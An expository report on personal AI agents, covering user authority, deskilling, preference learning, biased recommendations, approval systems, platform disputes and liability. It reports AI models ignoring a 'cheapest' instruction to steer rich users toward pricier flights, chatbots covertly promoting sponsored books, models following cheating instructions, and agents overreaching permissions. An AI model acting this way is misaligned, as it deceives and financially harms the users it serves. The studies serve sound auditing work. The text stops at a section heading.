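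Skill is therefore different from authority, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats the two separately. In its account, people working with AI must catch errors and also be able to tell which decisions are theirs and which are someone else's, however confidently the AI offers to decide. This can be hard in practice because people seldom know everything they want in advance, and an agent has to learn much of it as it works.

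The hardest cases are those in which the agent seems to know the user's goals better than the user does. Imagine an accountant who wants to quit his job and open a bakery. His agent has years of his messages, and its past predictions of whether he would regret a decision were right 85% of the time, while his own were right 60% of the time. It now estimates an 80% chance that he will regret leaving. If he tells it to send his resignation letter, should it refuse?

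There is a reasonable argument that it should. The regret would be his, so the agent isn't imposing its own values. He already lets it correct his arithmetic and his guesses about the cost of ovens. His guess about how he will feel in three years is also a prediction, and a worse one than the agent's.

But a prediction of regret doesn't settle the decision. If he is leaving because he is sure he won't regret it, he is probably mistaken, and the agent should tell him so. But he may accept the 80% estimate and still want to go, because he would rather try and fail than spend his life wondering. In that case he and the agent agree about the facts, and the agent has no mistake to correct, even though it is better at predicting them.

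Besides the 80% chance that he'll regret leaving, he needs to know the chance that he'll regret staying. If that is 85%, the forecast slightly favors the bakery. This second number is harder to trust, because he lives through only one of his options and the agent can't check its predictions about the others. The choice may also change him, so that after ten years he might be glad of whichever option he took. It isn't obvious that what he would want then should override what he wants now.

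People do sometimes protect their later interests from what they may want in the moment, as when they lock up savings or give a friend their car keys before a party, but they set those limits themselves. If the accountant had told his agent in January to hold any resignation letter for two weeks, it should hold this one, and it would be acting on his authority. Other grounds for refusing, such as serious harm to someone else or a mental state in which he can't understand what he is doing, don't depend on the agent being better than he is at predicting regret.

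So the agent should give him both forecasts and its reasons, perhaps suggest that he ask for six months' leave first, and then send the letter if he still wants it sent. This assumes that it matters whether he runs his own life, and not only how satisfied he is with it later. If so, a rise in the agent's accuracy from 85% to 99% gives him a stronger reason to listen but does not entitle the agent to refuse to send the letter. Anyone who thinks only his later satisfaction matters should let a sufficiently accurate agent refuse.

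### Loss of skill

People who hand a task to an agent get less practice at it, and may become worse at noticing the agent's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centers used the AI on some days and not on others, and the study looked mainly at examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

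The AI may not have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening program, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists, so the patients may also have been different. The centers with the best earlier results had the largest declines, as one would expect if those results had been partly luck.

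Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain another of the study's figures. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without the AI. So would doctors looking less carefully, even when they had the AI's help.

In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation. They argue that doctors who get reliable help with one part of a job practice it less and pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that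 doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. The researchers who ran the study replied that it was hypothesis-generating.

A larger trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% afterward, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI. The rate for experienced doctors barely changed, going from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

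Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm may occur only while people expect help. But a loss of skill among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors could have been hidden, because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase and all of them had gained experience by then. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also reports reassuring signs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

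Most users of personal AI agents have less skill to lose than these doctors, and less need of it. Someone who forgets how to compare phone contracts loses little as long as her agent is available and does it well. She loses more if she can no longer recognize a bad contract, because then she can't correct the agent or tell when to replace it. She can guard against this by occasionally doing a task herself before looking at the agent's version, as the skin doctors did with their questions. If she also counts how many of the agent's errors she corrects and how many of its right answers she replaces with wrong ones, she will learn which of her overrides are worth making.

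## How an agent learns and follows its user's wishes

A user chooses her own goals, and her agent has to find out what they are. Suppose she tells it to book a flight to Chicago for her cousin's wedding. The agent gets the date from her email and her usual airport from past bookings, searches for flights, ranks them, and then either buys a ticket or asks her a question. Even an agent that is excellent at finding flights can make mistakes at any of these steps.

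### Stating the wish

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between what a user cannot express and what an agent misunderstands. Even a user with definite tastes couldn't rank the whole Netflix catalog for an agent. But an agent can also misunderstand a clear request. If a user asks for a hotel near the church and ends up with a long walk, she may have forgotten to mention her bad knee, or the agent may have found the wrong church. A better model would probably find the right church, but not learn about the knee unless it asked.

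Both problems get worse as the number of relevant preferences grows. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent needs to know how much money she would give up to sell a month sooner. Someone buying a house may care about the commute, the schools, the layout, the neighbors and a dozen other things. If an agent is right about each preference 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will be right about both of a seller's preferences 90% of the time but all sixteen of a buyer's only 44% of the time. A buyer can be happy with a house that is wrong in one respect, but Shahidi and colleagues still expect people to adopt agents more readily where preferences are simple.

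*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) gives an extreme version of this argument. In its mathematical model, a personality is a point in a space with many dimensions, and an AI clone is a slightly inaccurate copy of it. People can either meet a few potential partners in person or let their clones search an unlimited pool. If personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person gives a better match on average than the clones' unlimited search. However, the clones make the final choice in this model, and an agent that only drew up a shortlist could do better.

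Sometimes the user has no preference yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) sort a product's features by what a buyer needs before she can form an opinion. She can name her budget right away, but may have to see some sweaters before she knows which neckline she likes, and may need an explanation before she can choose between two fabrics. The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, and each needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Examples enabled people to state a preference in 85% of cases, and explanations did so in 75%.

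They also tested five AI models on simulated shoppers who learned in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but when it had to learn them in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right product only 27.6% of the time. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but almost never explained anything. Some shoppers failed to pick the right product even when it was on the agent's final list, because they hadn't learned what to look for. Interviewing users beforehand, as Anthropic did in its bargaining experiment Project Deal, can bring out preferences they already have, but someone who has never heard of lug depth can't say what depth they want.

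### Filling the gaps

An agent can use its user's history to fill in some of the details missing from a request. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 130 incomplete requests, giving them the phone of an invented person with 3,051 past events across 26 apps. One request was to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent could work out which restaurant from past reservations, but only the simulated user knew the time and the number of guests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right on only 47.7% of the tasks. It correctly filled in 76% of the details it could have inferred and 51% of those that only the user knew.

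Giving agents more history helped only up to a point. Giving the model Qwen 3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score from 35% to 63% on the details it could infer, but giving it the full history raised the score no further. Agents also did worse when the user's habits had changed, for example from window seats to aisle seats, or when a request went against those habits.

Other tests suggest that agents often have the right information but don't use it. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tested agents that had to learn people's tastes from their web browsing. In 62% to 96% of one system's failures, depending on the model, its memory contained an adequate record of the preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether agents remember how a user likes to be helped. Some memory systems stored the preference but did not retrieve it when it mattered, and did no better than an agent with no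 memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but applied preferences where they didn't belong. A user who connects another five years of email may therefore give up much privacy for little improvement.

### Ranking the options

Personal data can also change which options an agent recommends, in ways the user did not ask for. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran about 325,000 trials with 13 AI models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who covered every combination of five two-way differences: rich or struggling, senior or entry-level job, healthy or chronically ill, settled or in upheaval, and living in a rich or poor neighborhood. The agents chose flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and graduate programs in computer science, with the same 200 options in each category for every user. Each agent recommended five, and the researchers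 recorded the average price. They then calculated

gap = average price recommended to the 16 rich users − average price recommended to the 16 struggling users

Because the two groups had the same mix of jobs, health, life events and neighborhoods, and made the same requests, a consistent gap must come from the financial information. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the rich users in every category with reliable results. These are the gaps for some of the models when they could look up the user's full profile:

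| | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the gap came from agents recommending more expensive options to rich users, though no seller was paying them to do so. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal data recommended flights that cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for struggling ones. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less.

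The agents could also infer from email who was rich. The invented inboxes had identical subject lines, but the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" showed $847,000 in capital gains for one user and $31,400 in wages for another. Agents that saw only the subject lines showed no significant gap. When they could read all ten emails, the flight gap was about a third as large as with the profile. It was often larger when they could open only two, perhaps because they tended to open the financial emails first and then had little other information. Claude Opus 4.8's gap, for example, was $248 with two emails and $59 with ten.

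Blocking the financial part of the profile brought every model's flight gap to within $17 of zero. Blocking other parts usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. Blocking the user's employment, for example, raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. So a user who wants to keep her wealth from affecting her agent's recommendations has to hide the financial information itself, which is difficult if she has connected her email.

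### When a price gap is harmful

A price gap alone doesn't show that an agent has harmed anyone. A rich user who asks for "a flight" hasn't said how much she would pay to avoid a layover, and the agent may be right to guess that she would pay more than a student would. To check that guess, researchers would need to know what each user would have chosen after seeing all the options, and invented users have no such preferences. An agent could also serve people badly without a price gap, for example by recommending a $600 flight to everyone.

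A user who asks for the cheapest flight has already decided how to weigh comfort against money, so a rich user and a poor one should get the same list. But given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. (Even a perfectly obedient agent would average more than the cheapest fare of $91, because it had to list five flights.) Rich users were shown flights that cost $208 more on average, which is a loss by the standard they set in their request.

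Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. Hardly anyone who asks for the cheapest flight, rich or poor, wants two layovers and a 5 a.m. departure, so that preference doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. The agent could have put the cheapest flight first and mentioned that a nonstop one costs $40 more, but the models rarely acknowledged that they had weighed price against anything else.

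GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the instruction less, with gaps of only $21 and $20, although Opus had the largest flight gap overall. Each trial was a single request from a user who was either very rich or struggling, and a study of real people with ordinary incomes might find smaller gaps.

### Acting or asking

Having ranked the options, the agent must decide whether to go ahead. It should ask a question when

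chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

If an interruption takes $1 worth of the user's time and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost her more than $10. So it should ask about the date of a flight but not the type of milk in a coffee.

Current agents ask their users too few questions. In the phone tests by Ning and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 asked about one question for every three tasks and obtained 44% of the information that only the user had. No other model obtained more than 26%. Agents sometimes noticed that a detail was missing and guessed, and sometimes didn't notice at all. One agent that had to book a round trip without knowing the dates accepted the ones the app had already filled in.

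Agents do better when instructed to clear up uncertainties before they start. This instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 39% to 54%, and the share of the necessary information it obtained from 26% to 85%. But it also raised the share of its questions that were unnecessary from about 40% to more than half. With more history, Qwen 3.8-27B instead asked fewer unnecessary questions but missed more of the necessary ones.

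### Why loyalty is hard to check

Suppose the agent recommends a $340 flight and says it is the best choice. The user could check by searching for flights herself, but she delegated the task to avoid doing that, and if the agent outperforms her, she may not find a better one even if it exists. A loyal agent might have rejected cheaper flights because their connections were too tight, but a disloyal agent could give the same explanation.

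Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, prove a related result about agents that choose how much a person works. A government that sees only incomes can't tell whether an agent follows the worker's preferences, because the same income can result either way. In their experiments, five AI models chose among work schedules. With faithful instructions, they always chose the schedule that scored best for the worker. With conflicting instructions, Claude still usually chose that schedule, but other models moved people toward longer or shorter hours. The worker knows how tired she is, which the government doesn't, but she doesn't see the schedules that the agent rejected.

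Judging an agent by its results takes a long time. Suppose the fair price of a user's flights typically varies by $150 around an average, and her agent costs her an extra $30 per trip. Even if she knew the average, she would need about 100 trips to clearly distinguish the extra cost from chance.

A user's impression of her agent isn't a reliable guide either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalog in which a fifth of the books had been secretly designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group noticed any bias. When the chatbot's users were warned and the sponsored books were labeled, 55.5% chose one, a drop that could have been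 chance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied AI advice about stocks. The AI changed people's rankings more when it related its case to their own circumstances, although it offered no new evidence and they did not find it more trustworthy or more likely to be right. A personal AI agent has access to many such details about its user.

### What users can do about it

A spending limit requires the least judgment from the user. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap between rich and poor fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because the eligible flights cost between $91 and $200, so the gap couldn't exceed $109. A limit on the payment card is safer than one in the instructions, because the agent can't ignore it. But neither stops an agent from spending $199 when $91 would do, and a user can't express what she wants from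 a house or a job as a single number.

Asking users to approve each action works badly when there are too many actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who approve many actions stop paying close attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one at a time approved 40% of those that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Among the first 94 participants, rules written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case review, though only 16 of the participants wrote rules.

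Companies increasingly have a second AI system review an agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic says its automated review did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has an interest in that result, because users get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research and commercial products, points out that users may have little or no control over such a reviewer.

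It makes more sense for users to save their attention for large or irreversible decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a version of this in OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent that asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required users to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. But a user who approves a $601 business-class ticket won't learn about the $91 seat on another flight unless the agent shows it to her. Always including the cheapest option on the approval screen would help her more than asking her to confirm a second time.

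A user can also ask a second agent to watch for manipulation by the first. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation. Among 150 participants, those without the program followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, and those warned in real time followed 53.7%. Requiring people to write a response to each warning didn't clearly help. Most participants in every group never reported any manipulation themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them much better at spotting manipulation.

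A second agent is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, models from different companies tended to recommend expensive options to the same users, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95 among the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. The user is therefore better off giving the second agent her request but none of her personal data. It will miss some things that matter to her, but it can't recommend expensive options because she is rich, and she can ask her own agent to justify any difference between the two agents' recommendations.

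Audits can find problems that no individual user could. An auditor can send the same request thousands of times on behalf of a rich and a poor invented user, as Priyanshu and colleagues did, and quickly detect what one person would need a hundred trips to notice. But the result describes a model's average behavior and may be out of date after the next update. Audits are most useful for choosing an agent, while limits, approvals and second opinions can catch a bad decision before it harms the user.

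### Dishonest wishes

Sometimes an agent harms other people by following its user's wishes. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people use AI to cheat. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% were. That fell to about 50% when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit." Any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, which may somewhat overstate how dishonest people were. Still, people seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to tell the machine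 exactly what to misreport.

The results were less dramatic when participants gave instructions in ordinary language, as users of personal AI agents do. About 25% of the written instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. In a second game, participants reported income, and the tax on it went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told people to declare, 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

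Human and AI agents differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now long out of date, so current agents may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. But providers would have to write a separate ban for every kind of task, and a user who wants to cheat won't add one herself.

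An agent may also lie when its user didn't ask it to. "Get me the biggest refund you can" is ordinary language, but it works much like the dial because it states a goal and leaves the method to the agent. An agent used to filling gaps in its instructions might claim that a zipper is broken when it isn't. Many people may prefer not to delegate such tasks at all. After both delegating the reporting and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

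## Who controls the agent

A user can instruct her agent carefully and still not get what she asked for, because the agent's provider and the platforms it uses also control what it does. Suppose she tells it to buy a good, cheap coffee grinder. She sets the goal and the spending limit and chooses which accounts the agent may use. The provider trains the model, writes standing instructions that she never sees, and can change both overnight. The platform that sells the grinder decides whether the agent can log in, what it sees there, and whether it can pay. Either company can stop the purchase or influence which grinder she gets.

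### Agents that users bring and agents that platforms lend

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to users while they are there, as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shopper looking for a grinder uses a bring-your-own agent if she sends Claude Duet to several shops, and a bowling-shoe agent if she asks the assistant built into one shop's website.

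Her own agent is more likely to act in her interest. It can tell her that the same grinder costs $15 less elsewhere, whereas the shop's agent may never mention other shops, either because the shop wants the sale or because nobody connected the agent to other catalogs. But the shop's agent can use the shop's internal data and tools, and it needs almost no setup. An outside agent has to work with whatever the shop shows to outsiders, and the shop can slow it down or block it.

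The user's own agent can also carry what it learns about her from one shop to another, while a shop's agent keeps what it learns inside the shop. If her agent learns that she hates noisy appliances, for example, it can use that when she buys a vacuum cleaner elsewhere. Outside agents save shops computing costs and some legal liability, but shops also lose information about how customers shop and chances to steer their choices.

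Few people will build their own model, so bringing an agent means choosing a provider, and some providers are also platforms. Google's Gemini Spark is a third-party agent in Amazon's store, but in Gmail it belongs to the company that runs the platform. A user might reasonably trust it to choose a grinder but wonder whether it favors Google when she needs a calendar or a video service. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) gives reasons to expect platform companies to do well as providers. These companies already have users and records of how those users work, people find familiar products convenient, and the companies can buy or obstruct new competitors.

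### What each way of earning money rewards

With a flat subscription, the provider earns more by keeping its customers, whether by serving them well or by making it hard to leave. It also saves money by doing less work. If a quick search for a grinder costs the provider 50 cents in computing and a thorough one costs $3, the provider loses the extra $2.50 unless the thorough search makes the user stay longer. If the provider charges for each use instead, it profits from long searches, including unnecessary ones. Shahidi and colleagues expect prices to rise with the stakes if more computing keeps producing better results. If the benefits level off, they think agents may instead be free and supported by advertising, or bundled with other products.

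If sellers pay the agent's provider a commission, the provider earns more when the user spends more. At 5%, it would earn $17 on a $340 flight, $4.55 on a $91 one, and nothing if the agent advised the user to stay at home or to book with an airline that paid no commission. It would be better for the user if the provider took a share of her savings instead, but that would reward the agent for exaggerating what she would otherwise have paid.

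A provider that takes commissions also has to consider the risk of losing her:

gain from steering = extra commission − chance that she leaves because of it × her future value as a customer

The expensive flight earns the provider an extra $12.45. If she would otherwise pay $20 a month for another year, her subscription is worth about $240, so steering her toward that flight is profitable as long as the chance of losing her is below about 5%. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22% of people noticed bias in a chatbot promoting sponsored books. If a fifth of those who noticed canceled their subscriptions, the provider would lose about 4.5% of its customers, and steering would still be profitable. Being a paying customer therefore doesn't protect her if the provider also earns money from sellers.

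Advertising creates a similar conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI decided to introduce advertising on ChatGPT, and Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that this brings in the incentives that degraded social media. Social media companies earn more when people spend longer looking at their screens, but when an agent buys a grinder while its user is asleep, nobody is there to see an advertisement. A provider that depends on advertisers could have the agent bring her back into the conversation more often, or sell places in the agent's recommendations, which she would find harder to recognize as advertisements. Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist advertising that contains no useful information. That is plausible when the advertiser tries to influence the agent from outside, but much less so when the agent's own provider sells the space.

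A provider that includes a free agent with a phone, a delivery service or office software benefits when the agent makes the rest of the bundle more attractive. It therefore has little reason to make the agent work equally well with a rival's calendar, and a user who wants a different agent may have to give up other parts of the bundle she likes.

### Whether a few firms could dominate

In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, published a report on this danger, "New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers". As Colville summarizes the argument, Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products people already use and promote the agents there. Colville counts 29 such products for Google, from Android to Gmail, and 18 for Microsoft. Once people depend on one company's agent for shopping, news and public services, the company could charge merchants high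 commissions, favor whoever pays it, and use what it knows about each customer to help sellers set prices. It would also gain political power by choosing what information people see. Colville accepts that these risks are lower if users can easily switch agents.

The market is already somewhat concentrated. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of it. According to BTW Media, this figure is worldwide and comes from Sensor Tower data for May 2026. It must mostly reflect chatbots, since most personal AI agents came out later. It also doesn't show how evenly the three companies split their share. Three companies with 28% each would probably compete much harder than one with 70% and two with 7% each.

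The figure partly contradicts the idea that companies that already control major platforms will win. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in the top three, though neither had a phone operating system or a popular email service to build on. Microsoft, which has Windows, Word and Outlook, is not. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites rapid releases and a continuing race for the best model as evidence of intense rivalry. Six large companies introduced consumer agents within a few months, which also suggests competition more than monopoly.

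Even when companies compete, users may not switch, because an agent is harder to leave than a chatbot. A chatbot's user can ask the same question on another website, but an agent's user would have to connect accounts, set permissions and correct mistakes all over again. If that took three hours and she valued her time at $40 an hour, switching would cost her $120. A rival that saved her $5 a month would take two years to make up for that. If her old agent could transfer its notes and settings, cutting the work to half an hour, she would break even after four months.

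The notes might not need to be long, since phone tests by Ning and colleagues suggest that 50 well-chosen past events can be as useful to an agent as a full history. Someone still has to choose those events, though. Bendinelli argues in *Can the Digital Markets Act free users' data in the AI age?* that EU rules on moving personal data could stop AI companies from using that data to lock people in. The OECD says that AI's expected economic gains depend largely on people being able to switch at low cost.

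Easy switching helps most with faults that users can see. People will leave an agent that is slow or keeps booking the wrong hotel, but most won't notice if it costs them an extra $12 a flight. Even with six providers, competition could therefore produce agents that do everything well except put their users' interests first.

### Platforms that block outside agents

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled that order on August 4.

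*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical details on which the ruling depended. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges decided that the agent was a tool and that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They rejected Amazon's claim under a similar California law for the same reason.

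The ruling was narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

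Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent had violated conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about its servers. Constantin (2026) reports both moves in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The appeals court has therefore removed one legal means of stopping agents, but it has not given them a right to access sites.

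Agents that run in the cloud, such as OpenAI's Dots, may also have a weaker defense than Comet, because OpenAI's own machines might contact Amazon directly and a court could decide that OpenAI was accessing the store. If the user is accessing it instead, she may be the one breaking the rules. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue users. The appeals judges had worried that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking law could make users criminals. Closing a customer's account would presumably be cheaper for Amazon than suing her.

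Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents skip the personalized parts of its pages, and told the court in the Perplexity case that it feared a "degraded shopping experience". Perplexity replied that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, according to FindLaw. Both concerns could be real, since an agent that goes straight to a product skips both the recommendations and the advertisements.

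Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A user might compare her agent to a friend she has sent to the shop with a list. The delivery app is the better comparison if the provider takes a commission from the purchase, and the friend is better if the user pays for the agent and it does only what she asked. Under either comparison, Amazon has a reasonable case for requiring agents to identify themselves, but identification would also make them easier to block.

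### Open protocols and the right to connect

A protocol is a shared set of rules that lets programs from different companies work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI models a standard way to connect to apps and data. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from 2025, users sign digital records of what an agent may buy, so a shop can check that the purchase is authorized.

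These protocols make connections easier, but they don't require anyone to accept one. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) therefore want authorized AI applications to have guaranteed permission to read users' data on major services such as Gmail and Slack, and to act there by sending emails or arranging meetings. A small provider could then compete with Google for a Gmail user. But letting agents act is riskier than letting them read, because a malicious or careless agent could send a thousand emails before anyone noticed. Somebody has to decide which agents to authorize.

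The EU's Digital Markets Act already gives some rights of this kind. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other companies need to reach customers. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* says gatekeepers that own operating systems must let users uninstall a preinstalled agent that isn't essential, and must give rival agents the same access to the phone's hardware and software as their own. A gatekeeper must also offer users a choice of agents if regulators classify its agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. These duties would help an outside agent run properly on an Android phone, but wouldn't give it access to a shop that blocks it. In April 2026 the European Commission set out draft measures for opening Android to rival AI services. Bruegel (2026) calls them the first important test of whether the EU will use its powers to keep one firm from taking the whole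 market.

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers agents. Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, find it surprisingly well suited to them. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, thinks it is far from certain that the act applies, because agents have different business models from the services the act was written for. The Open Markets Institute wants the European Commission to settle the matter by classifying the dominant agents as virtual assistants immediately, and complains that the Commission's review of the act promised no concrete measures on AI. The rules may also delay products. In June 2026, MLex reported that Apple was postponing its Siri AI service in Europe, blaming a lack of guidance on how to comply. A Commission official replied that gatekeepers were strongly resisting giving users a choice.

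### Contracts and mistakes

Suppose a user tells her agent to spend no more than $200 on a flight, and it buys a nonrefundable ticket for $601. The contract can still be valid under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted. The act allows software to form contracts even if no human has reviewed the terms.

If a human travel agent exceeded a user's $200 limit, she could refuse the ticket unless the airline had good reason to believe that the agent had permission. If she refused it, the travel agent might owe the airline money. With an AI agent, the airline sees an order from the user's account, paid for with her card, with no sign of the limit, so it can probably hold her to the purchase. A signed record of the limit would strengthen her position if the airline had received it. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14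 days, including an unwanted grinder, but not flights or hotel bookings for particular dates.

The software has no money to repay her, so she would have to claim against the provider. The provider's terms may limit what it owes, and US courts often refuse to award damages for a purely financial loss from a defective product unless a contract or a consumer protection law provides for them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, manufacturers must pay for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data caused by a defect, even if they weren't careless. If a faulty agent ordered the wrong medicine and she was hurt, she might have a claim under the directive, but not for the extra $401 on her flight. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

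The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, used scenarios involving AI assistants to examine the law of England and Wales. It concluded that contract, consumer protection, data protection and human rights law together provide insufficient protection. *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the institute found the laws that do apply "an awkward fit". The institute counts systems that only talk as assistants, so its conclusion isn't limited to those that make purchases. It planned to develop recommendations afterward.

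One practical argument for making providers pay for ordinary mistakes is that they can spread the losses across all purchases. If an agent makes a $300 mistake in one purchase out of a thousand, the provider could cover every loss by charging 30 cents more per purchase. The provider can also fix a fault once for all its users, which no single user can do. The main objection is that full compensation would make users careless about their instructions, and it can be hard to tell a user's mistake from an agent's. Providers could partly address this by covering only purchases that break a recorded limit, as the $601 ticket did.

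### Whether providers owe loyalty

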